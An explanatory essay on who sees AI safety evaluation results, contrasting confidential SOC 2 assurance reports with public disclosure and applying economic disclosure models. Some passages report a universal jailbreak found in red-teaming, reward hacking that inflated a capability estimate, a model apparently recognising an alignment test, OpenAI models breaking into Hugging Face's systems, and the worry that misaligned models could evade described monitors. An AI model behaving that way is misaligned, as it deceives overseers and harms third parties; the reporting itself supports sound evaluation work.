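# Private assurance reports versus public disclosure of AI safety evaluation results

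## Who can see the results of an AI safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model can do or help with, how the model tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run some of these tests themselves and have outside organizations run others. A developer can keep a result inside the company, show it to customers who agree to keep it confidential, give it to a government or publish it. It can also share different parts of a result with different readers.

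Companies differ widely in how much they disclose. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those 31 models had a published result by launch. The companies may have tested many more models privately, but outsiders can't tell those from untested ones.

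### What testers produce

In the simplest evaluations, a tester asks a model a fixed set of questions and counts the acceptable answers. Current models also use tools and work through multi-step tasks, so the tester has to supply a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that surround the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts the claims a test can support into three groups: that a model can do a certain thing, that its safeguards withstand a certain attack, and that one model outperforms another under equal conditions.

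Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. It mainly produces working attacks, with records of what they got out of the model. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past safeguards on many different requests. The jailbreak drew out prohibited hacking content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. The team also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the jailbreak working from one turn to the next, and publishing that harness would be very different from announcing that the jailbreak exists.

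Third-party evaluators, such as AISI and the nonprofit METR, are outside bodies that test a model or check a developer's claims. To test an unreleased model, they usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require evaluators to get written approval before they publish, and class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Terms like these give the developer some control over what an evaluation report says and whether it is published. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings without the developer's editorial control. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant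 control over what evaluators publish.

Most of the results the public sees appear in system cards and risk reports. A system card is a public document in which a developer reports tests of a model, usually when it releases the model. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that OpenAI includes summaries of outside tests in its system cards and has the final say on their content. A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about how much risk its models and practices pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company's risk reports to explain how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the protections in place relate to one another. Anthropic publishes these reports after redacting passages about, for example, its training methods and the organizations it works with.

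### The parts of a result

An evaluation result has at least seven parts, and a reason that justifies sharing one part may not justify sharing another.

Anyone can see the headline finding, which gives the conclusion in a sentence, such as that a model cannot give a novice much help with a biological weapon or that a monitoring system misses one kind of sabotage. An attacker learns little from it beyond which model or system is worth attacking, and if the finding is bad, most of the damage is to the developer's reputation. However, readers who see only the headline have to take the tester's word for it.

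The score comes next, with its uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. This is the range of scores to expect on other, similar sets of questions. A second model that scores 87 may be no better. If the two models answered separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about five points, more than the four-point lead. Four times as many questions would halve that error. The interval contains nothing an attacker could use, and a table of scores without it can rank models by differences that are only noise.

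Scores also depend heavily on the method. METR first estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability) at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In one of AISI's hacking tests, raising the amount of text the model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. OpenAI describes a test in which the evaluator Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that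 it recognized a test of its alignment. A reader who saw only the score would have missed this reason for caution. But a full account of the method can expose trade secrets, and for a test of safeguards it can come close to giving instructions for an attack.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the test questions. Some question sets contain detailed answers about making weapons or breaking into computers. Any published set, even a harmless one, can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the questions. ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with invented examples, and that they hold back a large share of any test set they want to reuse.

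Successful attacks are the most obviously dangerous part of an evaluation's results, and also the part the developer most needs, since it cannot fix a flaw it does not know about. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the evaluator Transluce separates security vulnerabilities from most other problems, such as behavior that makes a model unreliable or bad for its users' wellbeing. It gives developers advance notice of vulnerabilities, which it defines as clear-cut flaws that malicious people could soon exploit and that a specific technical fix would close.

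Descriptions of safeguards need a similar division. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish the training that shapes a model's behavior from the monitors and filters that catch violations. Describing the monitors could reveal a specific weakness, while describing the training generally will not. People could exploit such a weakness, and the paper also raises the concern that misaligned models could use this information to evade the safeguards around them.

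The developer's response comes last and covers what the company fixed, what it declined to fix and why. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its estimate of the worst misuse of its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. It then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. Such a record lets readers follow up on findings, but it can also amount to a list of unresolved problems.

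### The possible readers

The developer's staff can repair a flaw, and its executives and board can delay a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the board and relevant executives the full, unredacted report of any outside audit. These readers have the most power to act on bad news, but they also have the most to lose from it. The paper also describes safety teams facing internal pressure to narrow their work or sign off early so that a product ships on time.

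Customers can use a result to choose between models, to restrict what they use a model for, or to show later that they took reasonable care. Software vendors already provide customers with SOC reports, often under a confidentiality agreement, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls. Investors and insurers have similar uses for evaluation results. All three groups can put pressure on a firm by acting on what they know about it, which is called market discipline.

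Customers put less pressure on developers to reduce externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. A hospital that licenses a model has good reason to ask whether it gets drug doses right, but much less reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a power grid. Brundage and colleagues see a large role for markets, but they give unpriced externalities as one reason markets may not be enough. They also point out that some frontier developers hardly sell to businesses at all.

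Other developers who see a rival's evaluation results could copy its monitoring technique or avoid its mistakes. They could also copy its products or race to keep up. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company disclosed that it had moved a large share of its computing power into automating its own research, competitors might feel they had to do the same.

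Governments can write rules and, where the law allows, order changes. *AI Companies Should Report* (2025) proposes requiring developers to tell approved government bodies what a model can do both before and after they add safeguards, with a minimum standard of reporting for everyone else. For now, a government's access can depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The US administration had refused to publish its own framework for AI security, so Americans could not see the standards their government was applying.

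When evaluation results are public, outside researchers can look for errors in a test, try to reproduce it and build better ones. The results are also available to third parties harmed by AI, to voters and journalists who can object to those harms, and to would-be attackers. A publisher cannot choose which of these groups reads a document, or take it back once they have it.

### The two positions

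One side holds that independent auditors should read the sensitive material and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on, because much of the detail is "legitimately confidential" and takes an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues set out this view at length. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives practical reasons for confidentiality: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as computing and training details, is commercially sensitive. A confidential review can also be franker, since a company that expects to publish whatever it finds may prefer not to look very hard. People can hold this position without trusting the developers. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework", and they propose graded AI Assurance Levels to show how much an auditor has verified.

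Supporters of public disclosure hold that outsiders cannot judge a safety claim without the evidence behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of whether AI systems might escape human control is too young for an expert's verdict to settle much, so evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can and let readers form their own views. Cotra, who works at METR, would apply the same rule to evidence about evaluators, because readers cannot tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one by the verdict alone. This worry has some basis, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Redaction can also remove evidence that readers need. A person with knowledge of past reviews told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

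In practice, the two sides partly agree. Cotra accepts some redaction, and METR held back its prompts and code when it reported on an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Brundage and colleagues want a public summary of every audit. The two sides mainly disagree over how far a reader who cannot see the evidence should rely on someone who has seen it.

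Some confidential findings become less sensitive over time. A jailbreak loses most of its danger once the developer has blocked it, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. One of the OpenAI contract excerpts lifts confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. A dataset of weapons questions, however, may stay dangerous indefinitely. Evidence about a model's abilities is most useful before release, while the decision is still open, but confidentiality also tends to be tightest then. The question is therefore which audience should have each part of a result, and when.

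## How SOC reports give customers private assurance

A company that buys software can rarely inspect the vendor's systems, so it may ask for a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report on how the vendor protects customers' data or processes their transactions. Some AI companies already share SOC reports with customers. These reports don't cover what a model can do or how it behaves, but they are a familiar example of assurance written for selected readers, and fifteen years of use have exposed some of its weaknesses.

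### From SAS 70 to SOC

SOC reports come from financial auditing. If a company hires an outside firm to run its payroll, the firm's errors can end up in the company's accounts. The company's auditor therefore needs to know about the payroll firm's controls, meaning the rules, checks and technical barriers that prevent or catch problems. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70), which allowed one auditor to examine the payroll firm and write a report that all its customers' auditors could use.

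Companies then began to outsource much more than payroll, and they wanted to know whether vendors kept their data secure. SAS 70 was poorly suited to answering that question, but vendors still advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified". Going Concern's *SOC 2* archive page records that a newer standard, SSAE 16, superseded SAS 70. In 2011 the AICPA introduced the SOC reports, and the Journal of Accountancy's *3 faces of SOC* links their creation to the rapid growth in outsourcing.

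SOC 1 kept the old purpose of helping financial auditors, while SOC 2 covers security and related matters. GBQ's *SOC Reporting Services* describes SOC 3 as a high-level, public-facing summary of a SOC 2 examination. SOC 1 and SOC 2 are restricted-use reports, written only for named kinds of readers, whereas SOC 3 is a general-use report that anyone may read. The table draws partly on RSM Canada's *Effective SOC reporting*.

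| | SOC 1 | SOC 2 | SOC 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls that affect customers' financial reporting | Controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Same as SOC 2 |
| Detail | Full description of the system, sometimes with tests and results | Full description of the system, sometimes with tests and results | Opinion and short description, without tests and results |
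| Intended readers | The vendor, its customers and their auditors | Informed customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators | Anyone |

SOC reports are attestations rather than certificates, a point Amato (2026) discusses with an AICPA official in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. An attestation is an independent accountant's formal opinion on claims that a company makes about itself. While a certificate shows that a company passed, an attestation states what the company claimed, which standard the accountant applied and how far the accountant agrees, so a customer has to read it to learn much from it.

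### How a SOC 2 examination works

The process usually starts when a customer asks for a report. In *Delve into compliance theatre*, Patrick McKenzie, a writer on financial and software infrastructure and a former compliance officer for medical data, explains that a company's controls may require all its vendors to have SOC 2 reports. The company then asks every vendor for one, and those vendors ask their own vendors. Purchasing software now sends many of these requests automatically. McKenzie says a start-up may get its first request over a $15,000 trial with another start-up.

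The vendor chooses and pays an accounting firm and decides what the examination will cover. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* is a useful example because METR, an evaluator, is here the organization being examined. Developers that share unreleased models with METR want to know that it can keep them confidential. The report covers the platform on which METR runs its evaluations, as of August 1, 2025. METR excluded its engineers' sandboxes and other non-production accounts.

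METR's management wrote a description of the system that included a network diagram, the software in use, the duties of its roughly 30 staff and the kinds of data it holds. The most sensitive data includes information about the performance, identity or even existence of unreleased models. Management also signed an assertion that the description was accurate and that the controls were suitably designed. The auditor, a Florida firm called Insight Assurance, then gave its opinion on both claims.

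In a SOC 2 audit, the auditor judges the controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which cover five categories of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. METR chose only security. The security criteria fall into nine groups, which range from how the board supervises management to how staff log in, change software and respond to incidents.

The criteria set goals, and each company chooses how to meet them. One criterion requires a commitment to integrity and ethical values, and METR's controls for it include background checks, a code of conduct, confidentiality agreements and annual performance evaluations. Two vendors can therefore earn the same clean opinion with different controls. McKenzie describes SOC 2 as a low bar for routine competence that deliberately makes little allowance for the risks specific to each business. For example, the same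 criteria apply to a company that holds cryptocurrency keys and one that stores family photographs, although the two face very different attackers.

### Type 1, Type 2 and the test results

A Type 1 report covers a single date. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls, if they worked as designed, would meet the criteria. In a Type 2 report the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

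METR's description includes rules that the operations team removes departing employees' access within three days and that staff apply critical security patches within three days. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor considers whether such rules are good enough. A developer that reads METR's report therefore learns that the rules exist and that an accountant found them suitable, but gets no opinion on how often staff follow them.

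McKenzie gives an example of how a Type 2 auditor might test a control. Suppose 117 people left a company during the period and the company says it recovered their laptops. The auditor picks nine of them and asks when each laptop came back. If the company had actually lost 12 of the laptops, a random sample of nine would include none of the lost ones about 36% of the time. If it had lost half of them, the sample would almost certainly include some. This kind of testing is much better at catching a control that hardly works than one that fails occasionally.

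When a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception next to the description of the test. The vendor can add a response. An exception doesn't have to change the auditor's overall opinion, because another control may cover the same risk. For example, if a laptop goes missing but its disk is encrypted, whoever finds the laptop still can't read the data.

If the failures are more serious, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves everything except specified problems. An adverse opinion means the problems are serious and widespread, and an auditor who could not get enough evidence disclaims any opinion. A vendor with any of these can truthfully tell customers that it has a SOC 2 report, and a purchasing department that checks only whether the report exists won't learn which opinion the auditor gave.

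### The controls that other people run

Even when a report gives a clean opinion, some of the vendor's controls may work only if the customer does its part. For example, a vendor can't know when a customer's employee resigns, so the customer has to close that person's account. Accountants call these customer responsibilities "complementary user entity controls", and a careful customer will check that its staff carry out the ones listed in the report. METR's report lists none, since METR says it can meet its commitments without them.

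A vendor can also leave its subcontractors out of the examination. METR's platform runs largely on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which Insight Assurance did not examine. Insight Assurance's opinion holds only if AWS guards the data centers and destroys old equipment properly. METR receives AWS's own SOC 2 report and reviews it every year, or delegates the review. To check AWS's controls, a developer would need that report too, or would have to trust METR's reading of it. The examination also left out the controls at Hugging Face, which METR uses to access models and datasets and which OpenAI's models broke into.

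Insight Assurance signed its opinion on December 16, 2025, four and a half months after the date it covers. In the meantime, METR had moved its main internal work from one evaluation system to another, which it disclosed in the report.

### Why accountants restrict the readers

These conditions explain why accountants restrict SOC 2 reports. Someone who missed the exclusion of AWS, or didn't know what Type 1 meant, could easily take METR's report as proof that its systems are secure. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) describes SOC 2 reports as restricted to parties who know enough about the vendor's system and services. In METR's report, Insight Assurance lists these parties as METR's management, current and prospective users and business partners, the professionals who serve them, and regulators. It expects them to understand, among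 other things, the limits of internal controls and the role of subcontractors.

Restricting who can read SOC 2 reports does little to prevent misunderstanding, though the worry is reasonable. Vendors announce their reports on public websites, often with an AICPA badge, so the people most likely to misunderstand the result see it anyway, without the list of exclusions and conditions that would correct the misunderstanding. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, announced that it was "SOC 2 Type II compliant", but the Journal of Accountancy points out that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance".

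Separately, vendors want to keep the full reports private because the descriptions contain commercial and security details. An accountant's restricted-use paragraph defines the audience for the opinion but doesn't by itself oblige anyone to keep the report secret, so a vendor needs a confidentiality agreement for that.

The opinion in METR's report ends with a firm statement that nobody outside the specified parties should use the report, yet anyone can download it from METR's website. It includes the network diagram, the names of METR's monitoring and anti-malware tools, and the deadlines for installing patches. Some of this might help an attacker, but METR presumably thought the risk worth taking. Publication was also easier for METR than it would be for many vendors, because a Type 1 report contains no failed tests and so METR had no exceptions to explain.

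Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page for OpenAI offers OpenAI's SOC 2 report to people who accept a binding agreement, and viewing the material counts as acceptance. Readers may use the report only to evaluate OpenAI's services for their own company or its affiliates. They may show it only to colleagues who need it for that purpose and have signed confidentiality agreements. They need OpenAI's written consent to give it to anyone outside the company and its affiliates. If the law compels a reader to disclose it, OpenAI can ask for prior notice and help in contesting the disclosure. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's version of the service, sets nearly identical terms.

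A customer who found an alarming exception in OpenAI's report could ask OpenAI about it, demand changes to the contract or switch suppliers. The customer could not publish the exception, pass the report to a researcher or warn another company considering the same service, so each customer has to find the problem on its own. That may be good enough for a customer with a security team and a large budget, because its leverage comes from the contract. Someone whose data reaches OpenAI through the customer's product would not normally see the report.

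Goodfire offers the public more than a badge but less than the full SOC 2 report. In *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, it invites readers to request the full report and to download a SOC 3 report on the same audit. The SOC 3 report includes an accountant's signed opinion but leaves out sensitive details and the auditor's tests and results, so readers can't see, for example, how many laptops the auditor sampled. The public has to rely on Goodfire's announcement for the claim that the audit found no exceptions.

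### Do customers read the reports, and do the reports help?

Good figures on how many customers read the SOC reports they ask for are hard to find, and much of the evidence is anecdotal. McKenzie's small company recently received a request from a client's system for SOC 2 documents, which the company does not have. McKenzie invites listeners to guess whether anyone behind the contract knew the request would go out. This suggests that some requests are a formality, though one case can't show how common that is. But Jeff Cook of the audit firm Fortreum told the Journal of Accountancy that a report is worthless if the business partner who wanted it rejects it, which implies that some partners read reports closely enough to reject them.

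There is also little evidence that companies with SOC reports suffer fewer breaches or have better controls. Confidentiality makes this harder to study. A researcher would need to match a large sample of reports, including those with exceptions, to later breaches, but terms like OpenAI's forbid customers from sharing reports for such research.

Even a complete collection would not show whether SOC 2 examinations improve security. Companies with a lot of sensitive data probably face more requests for SOC 2 reports and attract more attackers, which would make the reports look useless. Examinations are also easier to pass for companies whose security departments are already orderly, so the reports would look effective even if the audit changed nothing. A researcher would have to separate both effects from any benefit of the audit itself.

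SOC examinations probably still bring some benefit. A company preparing for one must decide who is responsible for each control, and an auditor who asks about nine particular laptops may uncover a failure that management had missed. McKenzie recalls that staff often respond to such questions with silence, then frantic messages to each other. But the benefit depends on the auditor actually asking such questions.

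### When the vendor picks the auditor

The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose the client to a more lenient one. Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) blames this arrangement for auditors who approve whatever a client shows them. Probo sells compliance services, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the incentive is real, and economists have studied it in other markets for paid certification.

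Automation has also changed the market. Dozens of companies now sell software that helps vendors prepare for a SOC 2 examination. It can collect evidence directly from a client's systems, which is quicker and often better than sending an auditor folders of screenshots. Most of these companies aren't accounting firms and can't sign an attestation, so some refer clients to networks of accountants, often small firms. Some software companies promise results in weeks or even hours, which accountants told the Journal of Accountancy puts pressure on auditors to cut corners. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* criticizes newcomers that offer reports at steep discounts. Large firms have reasons to dislike cheaper competitors, though, and a low price doesn't prove that an audit was bad.

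According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026), a contract with a software provider can threaten an auditor's independence if it limits the auditor's ability to set the scope, obtain evidence or communicate deficiencies.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused the compliance start-up Delve of selling fake compliance in a post titled *Delve*. The post claimed that Delve hosted public pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the information security advisory firm IANS, describes further allegations that audit conclusions were written before the observation periods had ended and that reports marked controls as effective despite missing evidence.

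The accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet, emailed to Delve's clients in December, that allegedly contained hundreds of SOC 2 reports. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak but assured clients that it did not affect the validity of their reports. IANS describes a text analysis in which 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports shared nearly identical boilerplate, with the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports had word-for-word identical auditor conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word.

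Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates and that customers can choose their own auditor. It later promised clearer labels on its templates, formal engagement letters from auditors and direct contact between auditors and customers. Gazetteer SF contacted all 11 clients named in the original post, and its article *Doomsday for Delve* reports that only a handful replied and none of them defended the company. This shows how badly Delve's reputation had suffered but doesn't establish what happened in the audits. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026), published in May, still treated the allegations as unproven.

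The matching text is weaker evidence of skipped tests than it may seem, because auditors base their opinions on standard AICPA wording. Most of METR's opinion would fit another company if someone changed the names. METR's report also contains a leftover phrase, "throughout the period August 1, 2025", which makes sense for a Type 2 report but not for one about a single day. Honest work based on templates can contain such errors. Hundreds of reports with the same mistakes suggest that nobody edited them carefully, but an investigator would need the auditors' working files to determine whether anyone skipped the tests.

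The Delve case shows how confidentiality can hide boilerplate reports. A customer who receives only one report can't see that others repeat its text, and customers who sign agreements like OpenAI's can't pool theirs. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that template reports are obvious if you compare any five from the same firm. In Delve's case, that comparison became possible only after a leak. If vendors routinely published their reports, any outsider could have made it, though published reports would still not reveal whether the auditors had carried out the tests.

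The AICPA also supports comparing SOC 2 reports. Accounting firms already undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect samples of their work. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes May 2026 guidance that warns reviewers that inspecting a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see signs of elevated risk, such as implausibly short timelines, they may select about five examinations and compare them with one another and with earlier years. Reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests can lead the reviewer to class the work as "nonconforming", which can force the firm to take corrective action. The AICPA also planned to start contacting the reviewers of firms with SOC 2 practices on June 1, 2026.

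Customers can look up an audit firm's peer-review status in an AICPA database (Plante Moran, *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters*, 2026) and ask the firm for its latest review. So the SOC reports stay private, but some information about the auditors is public. Probo wants the AICPA to also publish the results of its enforcement actions, so that customers can see which firms it has punished and why.

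### What SOC 2 covers at an AI company

An AI company's SOC 2 report can cover who has access to customers' conversations, how quickly engineers repair known security flaws and what happens after a break-in. Good controls at an evaluator such as METR make it easier for developers to share unreleased models with it. A leak of a model's abilities or existence could harm the developer, and stolen credentials might let an outsider use the model before its safeguards were ready.

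A SOC 2 report does not cover how the model behaves. A hospital could learn from one that the vendor encrypts patient records and still not know whether the model gets drug doses right, helps with cyberattacks or hides its mistakes. The closest SOC 2 category is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. This works well for payroll, where each payslip has a correct total, but is much harder to apply to a chatbot that gives open-ended advice. It may also miss harmful uses, because a model that competently helps a criminal may be processing the request exactly as designed.

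Evidence about models also goes out of date faster than evidence about controls. OpenAI's report on Salesforce's site covers January to June 2025, and the site lists November 7 as the date of its last update. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. If the company kept the same rules for access to customer data, the report's tests of those rules were still fairly informative in November. A test of how an earlier model responded to requests for weapons advice would have been much less informative about GPT-5.

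The AICPA does not appear to have issued its own criteria for how AI models behave. The criteria in METR's report date from 2017, and the accompanying points of focus were revised in 2022. The Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, ran an article on accountants as evaluators of AI systems in November 2025, so the profession is at least interested in the work. The AICPA has extended SOC before. RSM Canada lists a separate SOC report on a company's whole program for managing cybersecurity risk. Other bodies already offer AI-specific certificates that developers can show to customers.

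New criteria for model behavior would be difficult to write. The AICPA's attestation standards require criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete, so that competent accountants who apply them to the same facts reach similar conclusions. Accountants can agree on whether an employee's account was still open three days after the employee left, but it is often not yet possible to judge what a model can do as consistently, since the answer can depend on the tools, the computing budget and how testers treat cheating, as it did in METR's estimates for GPT-5.4.

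An accountant could more easily attest to the narrower claim that a developer ran the safety tests it describes, ran them on the model it released, and reported all the results. Existing methods of sampling and checking records would suit that job quite well. Customers would have some protection against invented or selectively reported results, but they would still need an AI expert to judge whether the tests were any good.

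## What economic theory predicts about disclosure and testing

A developer that reports only its good results gains little if customers assume the worst about everything it leaves out. Economists have studied this problem since at least the early 1980s, mostly for ordinary products whose sellers know more than their buyers. They first found that, under certain conditions, sellers will disclose what they know even if no law requires it. Later models explain why real sellers often withhold information, and some of those explanations support using confidential reports.

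### Why silence can give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can say nothing or say something vague, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. A seller with seven apples in a box wouldn't say "at least six", because "at least seven" is also true and would bring a higher price. Buyers therefore take "at least six" to mean exactly six, and silence to mean an empty box. The seller does best by stating the true number.

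The same thing happens when many sellers differ in quality. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will expect an average of 2.9 from the rest, so everyone above 2.9 gains by revealing too. The expected average of those still silent then drops to 2.45, so more students reveal theirs, and this continues down to the lowest grades. Economists call this process unraveling.

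Grossman concluded that if unraveling occurs, a law requiring sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. This result holds even for a monopolist who never sells to the same buyer twice.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Milgrom stated that this assumes buyers can check both each piece of data and the salesman's claim to have reported everything. The second check is much harder, and it is the one an accountant would provide by attesting that a developer had reported all its safety tests.

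Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few pieces of data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman shows them the best ones. In that equilibrium, a developer that ran 40 tests and has customers who will read only five results shows them the five most favorable. The customers correctly assume that the other 35 results are no better than the worst one they saw, but they don't learn how much worse those results are.

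### When disclosure is costly

Disclosure can cost money, because someone has to verify the result, and it can help rivals. Smith explains how such a cost stops the unraveling, using a model that goes back to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983).

Suppose that sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and that disclosure costs a seller 15. Let t be the quality at which a seller is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. By disclosing, this seller gets a price of t and pays 15, which leaves t − 15. All the silent sellers have qualities between 0 and t, so buyers expect t/2 from them and pay that. The seller is indifferent when

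t − 15 = t/2,

which gives t = 30. Sellers below 30 stay silent, and buyers value them at 15. A seller of quality 25 would keep only 10 after disclosing and so prefers silence. A seller of quality 40 would keep 25 and so discloses.

Buyers in this example are appropriately suspicious of sellers who don't disclose, but they still can't tell a seller of quality 2 from one of quality 28. The quality threshold for disclosure is always twice the cost of disclosing, so at a cost of 50 or more no seller discloses.

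This supports confidential reports, since much of the cost of publishing a safety evaluation depends on who reads it. Suppose a report under a confidentiality agreement costs the seller 5 instead of 15. The threshold falls from 30 to 10, and customers see results from 90% of sellers instead of 70%. The public sees none of these results, but customers are better off if they are the ones who need the information.

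The cost of disclosure can also keep good news private. Smith distinguishes news that is good only for the firm from news that is also good for its competitors. A developer whose model is safer than the others has a strong incentive to say so. But if it has found a cheap technique that would make any model safer, disclosing the details would help its competitors catch up.

Sellers as a group don't profit from being able to disclose. The average price in the example is 50 whether or not anyone discloses, because buyers pay more to sellers who disclose and less to those who don't. But 70% of sellers spend 15 each on disclosure, so the average seller ends up 10.5 worse off than if all of them had agreed to stay silent. Developers might therefore prefer an industry norm of silence, even if each would disclose good results without one. Society doesn't necessarily lose from the spending, because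 a rival that learns something useful from a disclosure gains.

### When buyers can't tell who has a result

Sellers may stay silent even if disclosure is free. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. In Dye's model, as Smith explains it, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

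Now suppose disclosure is free for the same sellers, whose products' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If half the sellers have no test result, the other half will stay silent when their result is below about 41. Buyers pay about 41 for a product whose seller is silent, because most silent sellers have no result and their products are worth 50 on average. If only one seller in ten has no result, silence is much more likely to mean a low result, and the threshold falls to about 24.

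AI evaluations fit this economic model quite well. For example, leading Chinese developers have published safety results for few of their models, so customers can't infer much from one developer's silence.

A developer could reduce this uncertainty by listing the tests it ran, even if it kept the results confidential. A customer who knew that a test of drug-dosing errors existed could ask for the result and draw conclusions from a refusal. It is harder to confirm that the list is complete. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume that a private auditor can't certify that a firm lacks information about its product's risks. They think a government is more likely to be able to establish this, since it can compel testimony under oath and threaten criminal penalties. So an accountant who attests that a developer reported every test may be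 vouching for something an accountant can't verify.

### How forced disclosure can reduce testing

Requiring firms to disclose every result they have would address selective silence, but a firm could still avoid disclosing a bad result by never running the test.

Suppose a seller has one product that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Neither the seller nor the buyers know which, and a test to find out costs 10. Buyers will pay 50 for a product they know nobody has tested.

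If the law requires disclosure, a seller who tests gets 100 half the time and 0 the other half. That averages 50, or 40 after paying for the test. The seller would get 50 without testing, and so doesn't test.

If disclosure is voluntary and buyers expect no testing, they will pay 50 for a product with no disclosed result. The seller could then test in secret, disclose a good result and collect 100, or hide a bad one and collect 50. This averages 75, or 65 after the cost of the test, so the seller will test. Once buyers realize this, they stop paying anything for a product with no disclosed result. The seller still tests, because an untested product would now sell for 0. Buyers therefore learn the quality of every product, whereas they learned nothing under the disclosure law.

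Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied the case where tests are free. In the example, the seller would end up with an average of 50 under the disclosure law with or without a free test, so a seller who even slightly disliked risk would not run it.

Less testing isn't always a loss, though. In the example, voluntary disclosure makes the seller spend 10 on a test, but the average price is still 50. If nobody can do anything useful with the result, that 10 is wasted. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) calls such information "mere foreknowledge" and distinguishes it from information that can raise the value of the item for sale. It concludes that voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable.

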